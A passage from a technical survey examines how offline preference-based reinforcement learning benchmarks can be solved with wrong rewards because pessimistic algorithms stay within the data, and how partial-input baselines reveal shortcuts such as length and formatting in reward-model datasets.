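Choi and colleagues then trained policies on each dataset with the true reward and three wrong ones: zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They used implicit Q-learning (IQL), another common offline algorithm. The table shows the success rates on the eight main Meta-World datasets, over six training runs. The last two columns show policies trained on rewards learned from 500 labelled comparisons, one with a plain reward model and the other with LiRE, the method Choi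 and colleagues propose.

| Task | True | Zero | Random | Negated | Plain model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press-topdown | 88.3% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 67.2% |
| Box-close | 93.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 51.5% |
| Dial-turn | 75.4% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 2.4% | 50.2% | 79.1% |
| Sweep | 98.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 79.1% |
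| Sweep-into | 78.8% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 0.1% | 24.8% | 49.1% |
| Drawer-open | 100.0% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Lever-pull | 98.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 50.5% | 95.7% |

The wrong rewards fail on all of these datasets and on the three mixed datasets, where none exceeded 5%. In the Control Suite, the closest result was on a walking task, where IQL earned a return of 840 with the true reward and 234 with random rewards. Applying the degradation formula to these scores, with the three wrong rewards as the alternatives, gives a lowest value of about 69% across all 14 datasets. However, this check covers only IQL, and the D4RL results suggest that another algorithm could give a different answer.

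The results with wrong rewards also help interpret the other scores. The plain model's 24.8% success rate on sweep-into is little evidence that it learned anything useful, because a reward of zero reached 24.7%. The plain model also did no better than a zero reward on the two button-press tasks, but its 98.1% on drawer-open is good evidence that it learned something useful there.

Choi and colleagues also tested five earlier methods and write that these are rarely better than the plain model. That is roughly right on average, but not for every task. The plain model succeeded 40% of the time across the eight tasks. Preference Transformer, which uses a larger reward model, averaged 41%, but did much better than the plain model on lever-pull and much worse on sweep. OPRL, the method from Shin and colleagues, averaged 43%. Two methods that train a policy without a separate reward model averaged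 24% and 15%, and the second is not far above the 10% for zero reward. SeqRank, the best of the five, averaged 50%, and LiRE averaged 75%.

LiRE differs from the plain model in two ways. First, it builds ranked lists of clips instead of asking about unrelated pairs. It finds each new clip's place by comparing it with the middle clip of the list, then with the middle clip of the upper or lower half, and so on. Any two clips in the finished list can then serve as a training pair, which yields about eleven pairs per label. Second, LiRE keeps the scores positive and replaces e^(r(A)) with r(A) in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the probability that A wins becomes r(A) / (r(A) + r(B)). For A to have a 90% chance of winning, the usual formula requires a gap of 2.2 between the scores, while the new one requires A's score to be nine times B's. This pushes the rewards for the best clips further from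 the rest.

On button-press-topdown, ranked lists alone raised the success rate from 9.6% to 12.9%, the new formula alone raised it to 36.9%, and the two changes together raised it to 67.2%.

The comparison favours LiRE in some respects, because its designers built the datasets, chose the settings and wrote the program that labelled the pairs according to the true reward. Training time also accounts for part of the gap. The main results come from reward models trained for 300 passes over the data. When Choi and colleagues raised this to 5,000, the plain model's average rose from 40% to 57%, and its score on button-press-topdown from 9.6% to 32.9%. LiRE still did better on six of the eight tasks, so the datasets can be good tests of reward learning even if the size of LiRE's lead depends on how carefully its rivals were tuned.

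### Different reward models, similar policies

D4RL remains in use. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used 12 D4RL datasets, with 60 comparisons each, to test five ways of tracking a reward model's uncertainty, which helps to choose the most informative questions. The reward models differed clearly in how much probability they gave to the correct choices on held-out pairs. But policies trained with IQL on the learned rewards performed similarly on average for all the methods, on par with policies trained on the true reward or slightly below them.

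Zhou and Biyik attribute this to a known pattern that a better fit to preferences does not reliably produce a better policy. Another possibility is that some of the datasets are insensitive to the reward. Their 12 datasets include recordings of an expert policy twirling a pen with a robot hand, and they acknowledge that the reward has little effect on offline algorithms when all the data comes from experts.

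They also trained a zero-reward policy on each dataset, following Shin and colleagues, and found that on most tasks performance was lowest with zero reward and highest with the true reward. This is evidence that the reward mattered on at least some tasks. But an average over 12 tasks can hide several where all the scores are close. If the five methods tie on a task and zero reward does far worse, all five reward models were probably good enough. If zero reward ties with them too, the task cannot show which reward model is better.

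The measure of fit may also explain part of the result. Doubling every reward raises the predicted probability that an option scored 2 is preferred to one scored 1 from 0.73 to 0.88, but it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Zhou and Biyik also normalised the rewards before training, which should remove most differences in scale. Two reward models could therefore fit the held-out choices quite differently and still produce nearly the same policy.

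*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) generates extra training pairs so that it needs fewer labels. Liu and colleagues tested it on 12 D4RL datasets, including three that contain only expert recordings. With CQL on the running and hopping tasks, the average score was 63.6 with 20 labels and 64.4 with 100. They suggest that D4RL's rewards are simple enough to learn from very few comparisons.

That may be true, but their main results include no trivial reward for comparison. On HalfCheetah-medium, CQL scored between 43.4 and 43.5 with all three reward-learning methods, although one used 2,000 labels and the others used 100. Shin and colleagues had found that CQL lost only 7.5% of its score on that dataset when they replaced the true reward with the average reward. The labels did matter on other datasets. For example, with IQL on HalfCheetah-medium-expert, the method with 2,000 labels scored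 91.0, and the two with 100 scored about 60.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does report results for wrong rewards. Its method chooses the comparisons that should reveal most about the best policy, and was tested on Meta-World with only ten comparisons per task. The paper also reports results for policies trained with zero, random and negated rewards on seven tasks, four of which appear in its main comparison with earlier methods. The table combines both sets of results for those four tasks. Scores are normalised returns over five training runs, and all policies were trained with IQL. IDRL is an earlier method for choosing comparisons. The table omits a variant of Preference Transformer, which scored lower than the zero-reward policy on every task except soccer.

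| Task | Zero | Random | Negated | OPRL | Preference Transformer | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that OPRIDE beats the wrong rewards on most tasks. They attribute this to a challenging dataset, since only 5% of it comes from a scripted policy that performs the task. But on push, a reward of zero beat every earlier method and came within two points of OPRIDE. On soccer, the negated reward also came within two points of OPRIDE. OPRIDE's large lead over OPRL on push is therefore weak evidence of how much OPRIDE learned, because a reward with no information has nearly the same lead.

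One plausible reason that zero reward can beat a learned reward is that IQL, like AWR, trains its policy to copy recorded actions, each with its own weight. Zero reward gives every action the same weight. A reward model trained on ten comparisons may give the most weight to the wrong actions, which is worse than weighting all actions equally.

Sweep also appears in the data from Choi and colleagues, where a policy trained on zero reward almost never succeeded. The 29.0 here is a normalised return, which can include credit for partial progress, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a task's name doesn't establish that it needs a learned reward, because that depends on the recordings, the algorithm and how the policy is scored. A zero-reward policy therefore has to be trained again whenever one of these changes.

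## Why does offline reinforcement learning turn wrong rewards into good policies?

Copying explains why a reward of zero works on expert recordings, but not why a wrong reward sometimes produces a policy better than the recordings. The "medium" Hopper dataset comes from a partly trained policy that stays up for 457 steps on average. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an offline algorithm called ATAC on this data with the true reward negated, which penalised staying up and hopping forward. The resulting policy stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average and scored 91.5 on D4RL's scale, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Behavioural cloning scored 53.3, and ATAC with the true reward scored 84.8.

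One explanation is that offline algorithms avoid situations the data does not cover, and in many datasets an agent can keep avoiding them only by behaving well.

### Staying within the data

An offline algorithm cannot try out actions, so if it overestimates one that the data does not contain, nothing will correct the mistake. Most offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic about whatever the data does not cover. Some subtract a penalty from the estimated value of rarely recorded actions, and others keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. ATAC scores each policy with an unfavourable estimate chosen from those that roughly fit the data.

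This pessimism extends to later steps. An action may be common in the data and still get a low value because it leads, a few steps later, to a situation the data doesn't cover. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". Behavioural cloning lacks this instinct because it ignores where an action leads.

Suppose a robot receives −1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Staying up indefinitely has a return of −100, and falling after 20 steps has a return of −18.2 if the robot earns nothing afterwards. The robot therefore learns to fall in online training. Suppose instead that an offline algorithm has no recordings of what follows a fall and assumes a pessimistic value of −200. Falling then has a return of −18.2 + 0.818 × (−200), or about −182, so staying up is better even though every step is penalised.

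Li and colleagues express this as a constrained problem. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted return of policy π under the true reward r, and r̃ for the possibly wrong reward in the data. Let c be a cost that equals 1 whenever the agent takes an action the data does not cover in that situation, and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le 0$$

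Because the cost is never negative, the constraint means that the policy must never leave the data. This constraint comes from the algorithm's pessimism and isn't programmed in explicitly. The proof covers every reward function that matches r̃ on the data, even if it is very low elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to find a policy that does well under all of them, including one that heavily penalizes leaving the data.

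### When the reward stops mattering

The constraint helps only if the policies that satisfy it are good ones. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias. Take every wrong reward in some class, find the policies that best satisfy the constrained problem for each, and measure how far the worst of these policies falls short of the optimal policy π\* under the true reward. Leaving out a term for approximate solutions, the data is 1/ε-positively biased if

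$$\max_{\tilde r}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi(\tilde r)} \big[J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where Π(r̃) is the set of best policies for r̃ that stay within the data. A small ε means that even the least helpful reward in the class leads to a good policy. If the optimal policy made all the recordings, the only way to stay within the data is to act optimally, so ε is 0 and the bias is infinite.

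The theorem also assumes coverage, meaning that the data includes every situation and action that the optimal policy would encounter. In symbols, the ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a) must have a finite upper bound, where d is how often the optimal policy takes action a in situation s and μ is how often the data contains that pair. Informally, the theorem is that if the data has this coverage and a positive bias, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data will learn a near-optimal policy from any reward in the class, and that policy will rarely go outside the situations and actions in the data.

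Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data is positively biased. They prove that ATAC and several other algorithms have the necessary kind of pessimism, though in simplified settings with finitely many states and actions. They also do not account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

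### A key and some lava

A small grid world illustrates the mechanism. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. Reaching the key gives a reward of 1, touching lava gives −1, and any other step gives −0.01. The data consists of 100 copies of a perfect episode and 400 copies of an episode in which the agent walks into the lava. Recordings stop when the agent touches lava or has not reached the key after 19 steps. An agent that reaches the key stays there until the end, so only successful recordings run to full length.

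Behavioural cloning copies the most common action, walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. Li and colleagues also ran PEVI, a simple pessimistic algorithm, with true, zero, random and negated rewards. In all four cases it reached the key and got the best possible return, 0.92.

PEVI works backwards from the end of each recording. With a reward of zero, the final state of a successful recording has a value of 0. The lava recording stops early, in a state with no further action in the data, so PEVI gives that state a value below the lowest possible return, which here means −1 or less. It therefore ranks the key above the lava. The negated reward gives 1 for lava and −1 for the key, so the value for missing data must be low enough to outweigh that difference of 2.

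The researchers deliberately built this bias into the data. The example therefore shows that pessimism can produce a good policy despite a wrong reward, but not that ordinary datasets have the same bias.

### Why Hopper has a length bias and HalfCheetah does not

In the grid world, the longest recordings are also the best. Li and colleagues call this a length bias and found it in most of D4RL's datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Episodes in both tasks end when the robot falls, so long recordings tend to have high scores. In Hopper's medium dataset, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't depend on how well the robot ran.

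In online training, a constant reward trains the robot to stay upright only if the reward is positive. In offline training, pessimism can favour staying upright whatever the reward's sign, provided that falling takes the robot outside the training data.

Offline reinforcement learning does not turn wrong rewards into good policies on the original D4RL data. The recordings include the step in which the robot falls, marked as the end of the episode, so a policy could fall and still stay within the data. Li and colleagues therefore deleted those steps from the Hopper and Walker2d data before training on wrong rewards. Deleting only the end marker would not have worked, because D4RL stores just a placeholder for the state after a fall.

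This preparation itself gives information about the task, because it singles out falling as something to avoid. It also means the wrong-reward policies and the ordinary true-reward policies learned from different data. To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data, the researchers also trained policies with the true reward after deleting the falls.

### Results from 16,000 agents

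Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets, 15 Meta-World tasks and a set of safety tasks. Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. IQL and CQL are more widely used, and the fifth, the decision transformer, predicts the next action from recent steps and a target return. Each reported score is an average over ten training runs. The table shows ATAC's results on ten of the D4RL datasets.

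| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper-expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
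| Walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 1.9 | 2.2 | – | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | – | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The recordings in Hopper-random last 22 steps on average, yet the policy trained on the negated reward stayed up for an average of 959 steps. The policy's score of 30.5 is roughly what a robot would earn by standing still for that long, so it had learned to balance but not to hop. The reward of zero appears to beat the true reward by 17 points on this dataset, but the gap shrinks to about 4 points when both policies learn from data without falls.

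Policies trained on wrong rewards did worse on the medium-replay datasets. These datasets come from many versions of a policy during training, so they contain many ways to stay up, and the algorithm needs the reward to tell which are good. With the negated reward, PSPI stayed up for all 1,000 steps on Hopper-medium-replay but scored only 31. The negated reward penalises moving forward, so the best way to maximise it while staying within the data was to stand almost still. Even so, the policies ATAC trained on wrong rewards did much better than behavioural cloning on both datasets.

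A good reward matters on HalfCheetah-medium-expert for a similar reason. Its recordings range in score from about 0 to nearly 100, and none of them ends early. With the wrong rewards, ATAC lost about half its score and did much worse than behavioural cloning. On HalfCheetah-expert, where all the recordings are good, the wrong rewards made almost no difference.

### Differences between algorithms

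CQL's low scores with wrong rewards on Walker2d-medium are not good evidence that the reward matters there. It scored between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong rewards and 81.4 with the true one, but deleting the falls lowered the true-reward score to 2.1. Deleting the falls also lowered IQL's true-reward score on Hopper-expert, from 110.3 to 24.3. IQL scored higher than that with all three wrong rewards, between 48.5 and 73.5. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable without signals for the end of an episode.

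The decision transformer was mostly insensitive to the reward. On Hopper-medium, it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 with each of the four rewards. Pessimism cannot explain this, because the algorithm is not pessimistic. It is closer to imitation, but it did much better than behavioural cloning on Hopper-medium-replay, where it scored 60.7 with a reward of zero. One possible reason is that it uses the previous 20 steps to choose an action, while cloning uses only the current situation.

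The amount of pessimism mattered as well. Li and colleagues tried four settings of ATAC for each combination of dataset and reward, and kept the one with the highest true score over two training runs. The most pessimistic setting scored highest on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets with the negated reward, and on 4 with the true reward. This fits the theory, since a more misleading reward should need a stronger penalty for leaving the data. But choosing settings by true score makes the results look better than a developer could expect in practice, because someone who has only a wrong reward doesn't have true scores to use.

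Two runs were not always enough to choose well. With random rewards on Hopper-medium-expert, PSPI averaged 101.1 in those two runs but only 58.8 over ten new ones.

### Robot-arm tasks that end at the goal

Success in Meta-World usually means moving an object to a goal, so a good episode should be short. Li and colleagues gave these tasks a different kind of length bias by changing the simulator so that an episode ended when the arm succeeded, and they marked that ending as a state that lasts forever. Failed episodes lasted 500 steps. In the original simulator, every episode lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data does not generally have a positive bias.

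Each dataset contained 10 recordings of a scripted policy that performs the task and 100 of the same policy with noise added. The researchers tested the trained policies on goals absent from the data. On a peg-insertion task, behavioural cloning succeeded 58% of the time. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward, 83% with random rewards and 92% with the negated reward. The last result is surprising because the negated reward is never below zero, so a long failure accumulates more reward than a quick success.

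In some cases, though, wrong rewards did lower success rates. On a drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with the true reward and 35% with a zero reward, while cloning succeeded 88% of the time. On the peg task, IQL's success rate fell from 60% with the true reward to 11% with the negated one.

Some of the successes come from the recordings. IQL trained with a reward of zero closed a box 54% of the time, about as often as behavior cloning (57%).

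### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues propose a way to measure data bias by training on wrong rewards. Let J\* be an estimate of the best possible return, and let the other three terms be the true returns of policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. The estimate is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\; 0\}}$$

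If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three wrong rewards leads to a return of 80, the estimate is 100 / (100 − 80), or 5. Rescaling returns so that the best is 1 makes ε 0.2, so the estimate matches the 1/ε in the definition. A worst return of 0 gives an estimate of 1, and a worst return of 100 or more gives infinity. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give estimates of about 12 for Hopper-medium and 1.9 for Hopper-medium-replay.

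A dataset with a low estimate can still be a poor test of reward learning. The estimate for HalfCheetah-random is about 1.02, the value expected of data with almost no positive bias, yet ATAC scored 2.2 on it with every reward, including the true one.

Using the worst of the three returns can also hide a trivial solution. On HalfCheetah-medium-expert, CQL scored 75.2 with the true reward, 81.2 with zero reward and 42.4 with the negated reward. The negated reward keeps the bias estimate at only 1.7, even though zero reward beat the true reward. The degradation percentage from Shin and colleagues would be 0% here, because it compares the true reward with the best-scoring alternative. That percentage is the better check for a benchmark of reward models, while the bias estimate is more useful for judging how badly a policy trained on a wrong reward could perform.

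### Useful robustness or a confound?

Li and colleagues present the effect mainly as useful, because developers could apply offline reinforcement learning where a correct reward is hard to write, as long as they choose the data carefully. To test this, they deleted every step that broke a safety rule from 16 datasets in a safety benchmark and trained standard algorithms on the rest. ATAC kept its violations within the allowed limit on 9 of the 16. The best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset did so on 7, but often earned more reward than ATAC. ATAC exceeded the limit on all four tasks that involve moving in a circle. The researchers call the results of this test preliminary.

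This helps if the data already shows what people want. But someone has to know which steps to delete, so the choice of data supplies the information missing from the reward. Li and colleagues also warn that if the data is biased against what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour, and that relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct this bias. Offline preference learning depends on relabelling, so a policy that is robust to wrong rewards may also be insensitive to people's preferences.

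The effect confounds comparisons of reward-learning methods. Li and colleagues similarly argue that, without controlling for data bias, it is hard to tell whether an offline algorithm did well by maximising reward or by staying within the data. They recommend training with wrong rewards as well as the true one. Choi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues cite the paper in their work on offline preference learning. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also cite it.

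The size of the confound in an ordinary preference-learning experiment is less certain. The Hopper and Walker2d results come from data without falls, and a researcher who only replaces D4RL's rewards would leave the falls in. HalfCheetah doesn't have this problem because its episodes never end early. On HalfCheetah-medium-expert, ATAC scored 45 points more with the true reward than with a zero reward, a gap large enough to compare learned rewards. The decision transformer scored between 78 and 81 on the same dataset with all four rewards, so it would be of very little use for comparing them.

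## How much of a preference dataset can be predicted without judging the answers?

A constant reward cannot pass a test of pairwise accuracy because it gives both answers the same score, but other trivial solutions can. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, more polished or written by a better model, a program can identify them without checking whether they answer the question. Researchers can measure how predictive such cues are by hiding part of each example and seeing how often a model can still predict which answer was preferred.

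### Hiding part of the input

The method comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Doing this properly requires both sentences, but in 2018 Poliak and colleagues and Gururangan and colleagues separately showed that classifiers given only the second sentence scored far above chance. They could do this because the sentence's wording correlated with the label. For example, a sentence containing "nobody" was more likely to be labelled a contradiction.

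This kind of test is called a partial-input baseline. The researcher removes something the task should require, trains a model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with guessing and with a model that gets the full input. A model trained on complete examples may do badly on incomplete ones simply because they are unfamiliar, so the researcher needs to train a separate model on the incomplete ones.

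A high score from a model that sees only the answers is harder to interpret for preferences than for inference. Gibberish is a bad reply to almost any question, so such a model should beat 50% even on a very good dataset. The test can also miss shortcuts that need both the question and the answer, such as counting the words they share.

### Length and formatting

The simplest partial-input baseline ignores the words and measures only length. If it always picks the longer answer, its accuracy, leaving ties aside, is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is longer. This share was close to 50% on Community Alignment. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports it for the training sets of three collections of answers about images: 67.8% for RLHF-V, 59.8% for VLFeedback and 31.5% for POVID. Picking the shorter answer could therefore reach about 68% accuracy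 on POVID, so a researcher who tested only the longer-answer rule would wrongly conclude that length was no help there.

Preferred answers are also longer on average in all five parts of *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long answers. In the question-answering part, preferred answers average 1,463 tokens (word pieces) and rejected answers average 1,013. In the reasoning part, the averages are proportionally much closer, at 6,182 and 5,878. These averages don't show how often choosing the longer answer would pick the preferred one, because a few very long answers can raise an average even if most preferred answers are shorter than the rejected ones.

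Huang and colleagues argue that the difference isn't necessarily a bias, since longer answers often contain more useful information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* similarly argues that people usually prefer detailed answers, which take more words. A length rule that scores 65% may therefore reflect a real preference, but it is still a shortcut because it would also favour an answer made longer by repetition.

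Balancing a test set by answer length can show how much a model depends on length. Li and colleagues removed pairs from their test sets until neither the preferred nor the rejected answers were longer overall. Reward models that had never seen the images became only slightly less accurate, so they must have been using other cues in the text.

Formatting can also predict labels. The stray brackets in LoRe's data predicted them with about 98% accuracy, far higher than any of these length rules could achieve. Counting headings, list items and bold text is as easy as counting words, so it makes sense to report both. Neither count separates style from content, which requires tests that change one and keep the other fixed.

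### Judging answers about an image without the image

Answers about images allow a cleaner test, because a model can't check whether a description is accurate without seeing the image. Li and colleagues trained the same reward models on questions and answers twice, once with the images and once without. The table shows their accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
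|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| With images | Text only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

On VLFeedback, the text-only model beat guessing by 35.4 points, which is 95% of the 37.1-point margin achieved by the model with images. The share is 96% for RLHF-V and 99% for POVID. High accuracy on these test sets is therefore very weak evidence that a reward model can judge whether an answer matches a picture.

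The near-perfect scores on POVID are probably due to how its developers made the rejected answers. They inserted false details into correct answers, and these details often describe things the question didn't ask about. A model can learn to penalise irrelevant description without checking any of it against the image. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded the two answers in one such pair, the models with and without images both preferred the wrong one.

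The cues also failed on other datasets. Models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on held-out pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two, with a low of 47.8%. To link this drop to the text, the researchers split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only model ranked correctly and pairs that it got wrong. The model with images was, on average, 39.5 points more accurate on the first group. A gap this large suggests that the model with images relied heavily on the text, although some of the gap would exist anyway because both models tend to miss pairs that are mislabelled or hard.

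A partial-input baseline can also help with training. Li and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the full one and gave more weight to pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

### Removing or replacing the question

Standard reward-model training does little to make a model use the question. Most pairs of answers appear with only one question, so a model can reduce its training loss by learning which answers win without learning how they relate to the question. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested for this in a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B. When they replaced each question with others drawn at random from the same dataset, the gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values.

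This shows that the answers largely determined the gaps, but not that an answer-only model would be equally accurate. The pairs also came from datasets used to train the model, so it may have memorised some of the winning answers and would then prefer them whatever the question.

Mao and colleagues divide each gap into two parts, one that depends on the question and one that does not. For a given pair of answers, they look for the number b that satisfies

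$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta(x)-b)}}\right] = \frac{1}{2}$$

where Δ(x) is the gap when the question is x, and the average gives more weight to questions that are more likely to produce those two answers. Suppose there are two equally likely questions, with gaps of 3 and 1. Then b is 2, because subtracting it leaves gaps of 1 and −1, whose predicted probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27 average to one half. The model prefers the first answer by 2 regardless of the question, and the first question adds another 1.

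They used this number to choose training pairs, postponing those with a large b. This raised the average RewardBench score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 72% to 82%. A competing method that changes the training data reached 77%. The improvement fits the idea that preferences unrelated to the question were hurting the model, although concentrating on difficult pairs might have helped for other reasons.

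A more direct test used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), in which people wrote and compared the answers. Mao and colleagues copied some of the pairs, swapped the labels and added a sentence to the question to justify the swap. For instance, if people had preferred the longer answer, the new question asked for the shortest possible response. A model that reads the questions can fit both versions, but a small reward model trained normally on the mixture came to favour the answers that people had rejected. It averaged 46.4 on RewardBench, against 52.0 for a model trained only on original pairs and 51.6 for one trained on the mixture with the new method.

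The results are different for mathematics. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models trained to recognise correct solutions rather than preferred answers. A language model wrote n solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. The researchers then hid or replaced part of the reward model's input. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four sets of problems.

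| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question | Second half of solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, n = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama, scores the whole solution, n = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama, scores each step, n = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

Without the question, the reward models kept between 71% and 81% of the improvement over no selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models check whether a solution is consistent instead of understanding the problem. However, with the wrong question, both Llama models did slightly worse than no selection, so they must have been using the question. It is more likely that the models do well without the question because a written solution repeats most of the problem, including its numbers and what it asks for. Removing the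 question would then hide very little, which would make the test less informative for mathematics than for ordinary conversation.

### What the first half of an answer reveals

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept the question but trained a small reward model on only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of each answer in several preference datasets. The table shows the model's overall accuracy on RewardBench.

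| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Models trained on the first 40 to 50% of each answer did about as well as those trained on full answers, and on RLHFlow they did better. The result also held for the human-written text in SHP. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, average accuracy on four tasks was 88% with either the full answers or the first half, and about 70% with the first tenth.

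Some section scores changed much more than the overall scores, though. When the answers in the Skywork data were cut to 40% of their length, accuracy fell from 81% to 70% on RewardBench's Chat section and rose from 70% to 81% on Reasoning. When the RLHFlow answers were cut in half, accuracy on Reasoning rose from 60% to 84%. It's hard to see why removing half of each answer would improve a model's reasoning score so much. Qi and colleagues report one score per setting, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of these changes.

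One innocent explanation for the main result is that a reply's quality often shows early. The first sentence may refuse a dangerous request or misunderstand the question, and a writer who begins clearly will probably continue clearly. For many pairs, a reader could reasonably make the same choice after reading half of each reply.

Shortcuts could produce the same result. Cutting all answers by the same proportion preserves their relative lengths. If two answers have 400 and 200 tokens, the first 40% of each has 160 and 80, so the longer answer is still twice as long. The beginning of an answer may also contain a stock phrase or a heading that reveals which model wrote it.

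Cutting both answers to the same number of tokens would remove the length cue. Researchers could also show people only the beginnings and ask which answer is better. If their choices matched those of people who had read the full answers, the beginnings would contain enough evidence to judge quality. If a model could predict the preferred answer from the beginnings but people could not, the model would probably be using a cue that has little to do with quality.

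Another approach uses pairs that differ only near the end. Huang and colleagues inserted a factual or safety error at different points in long answers and found that a reward model's accuracy depended significantly on the error's position. A model that judged the whole answer equally well would detect the error wherever it was. The maths results also suggest that the beginning of an answer is not always enough to judge it by. When the Qwen reward model was given only the first half of each solution, its selections were barely better than no selection. But that model was trained on complete solutions, so unfamiliar input may account for some of the drop in performance.

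Qi and colleagues don't recommend relying on truncated data, even though it sometimes improved their scores. They warn that doing so may improve performance on benchmarks while moving models further from what people value.

### Where RewardBench's pairs come from

Many reward-model papers use RewardBench as a test on unfamiliar data, so any cues in it that predict the preferred answer matter. Lambert and colleagues assembled its 2,985 main pairs from existing datasets and some new ones. The preferred and rejected answers often come from different sources, as the table shows.

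| Section | Pairs | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Usually from a stronger model, such as GPT-4 Turbo | Usually from a weaker model, such as Alpaca 7B | The style of the stronger model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often polished, but answers a slightly different prompt | Few, by design |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal in 490 pairs, a helpful reply in 250 | The reverse | Phrases that signal a refusal |
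| Reasoning: maths | 447 | A reference solution written by a person | A wrong solution from a language model | Human or machine style |
| Reasoning: code | 984 | Correct code | Code with a bug | Few, since the pair may differ by one or two tokens |

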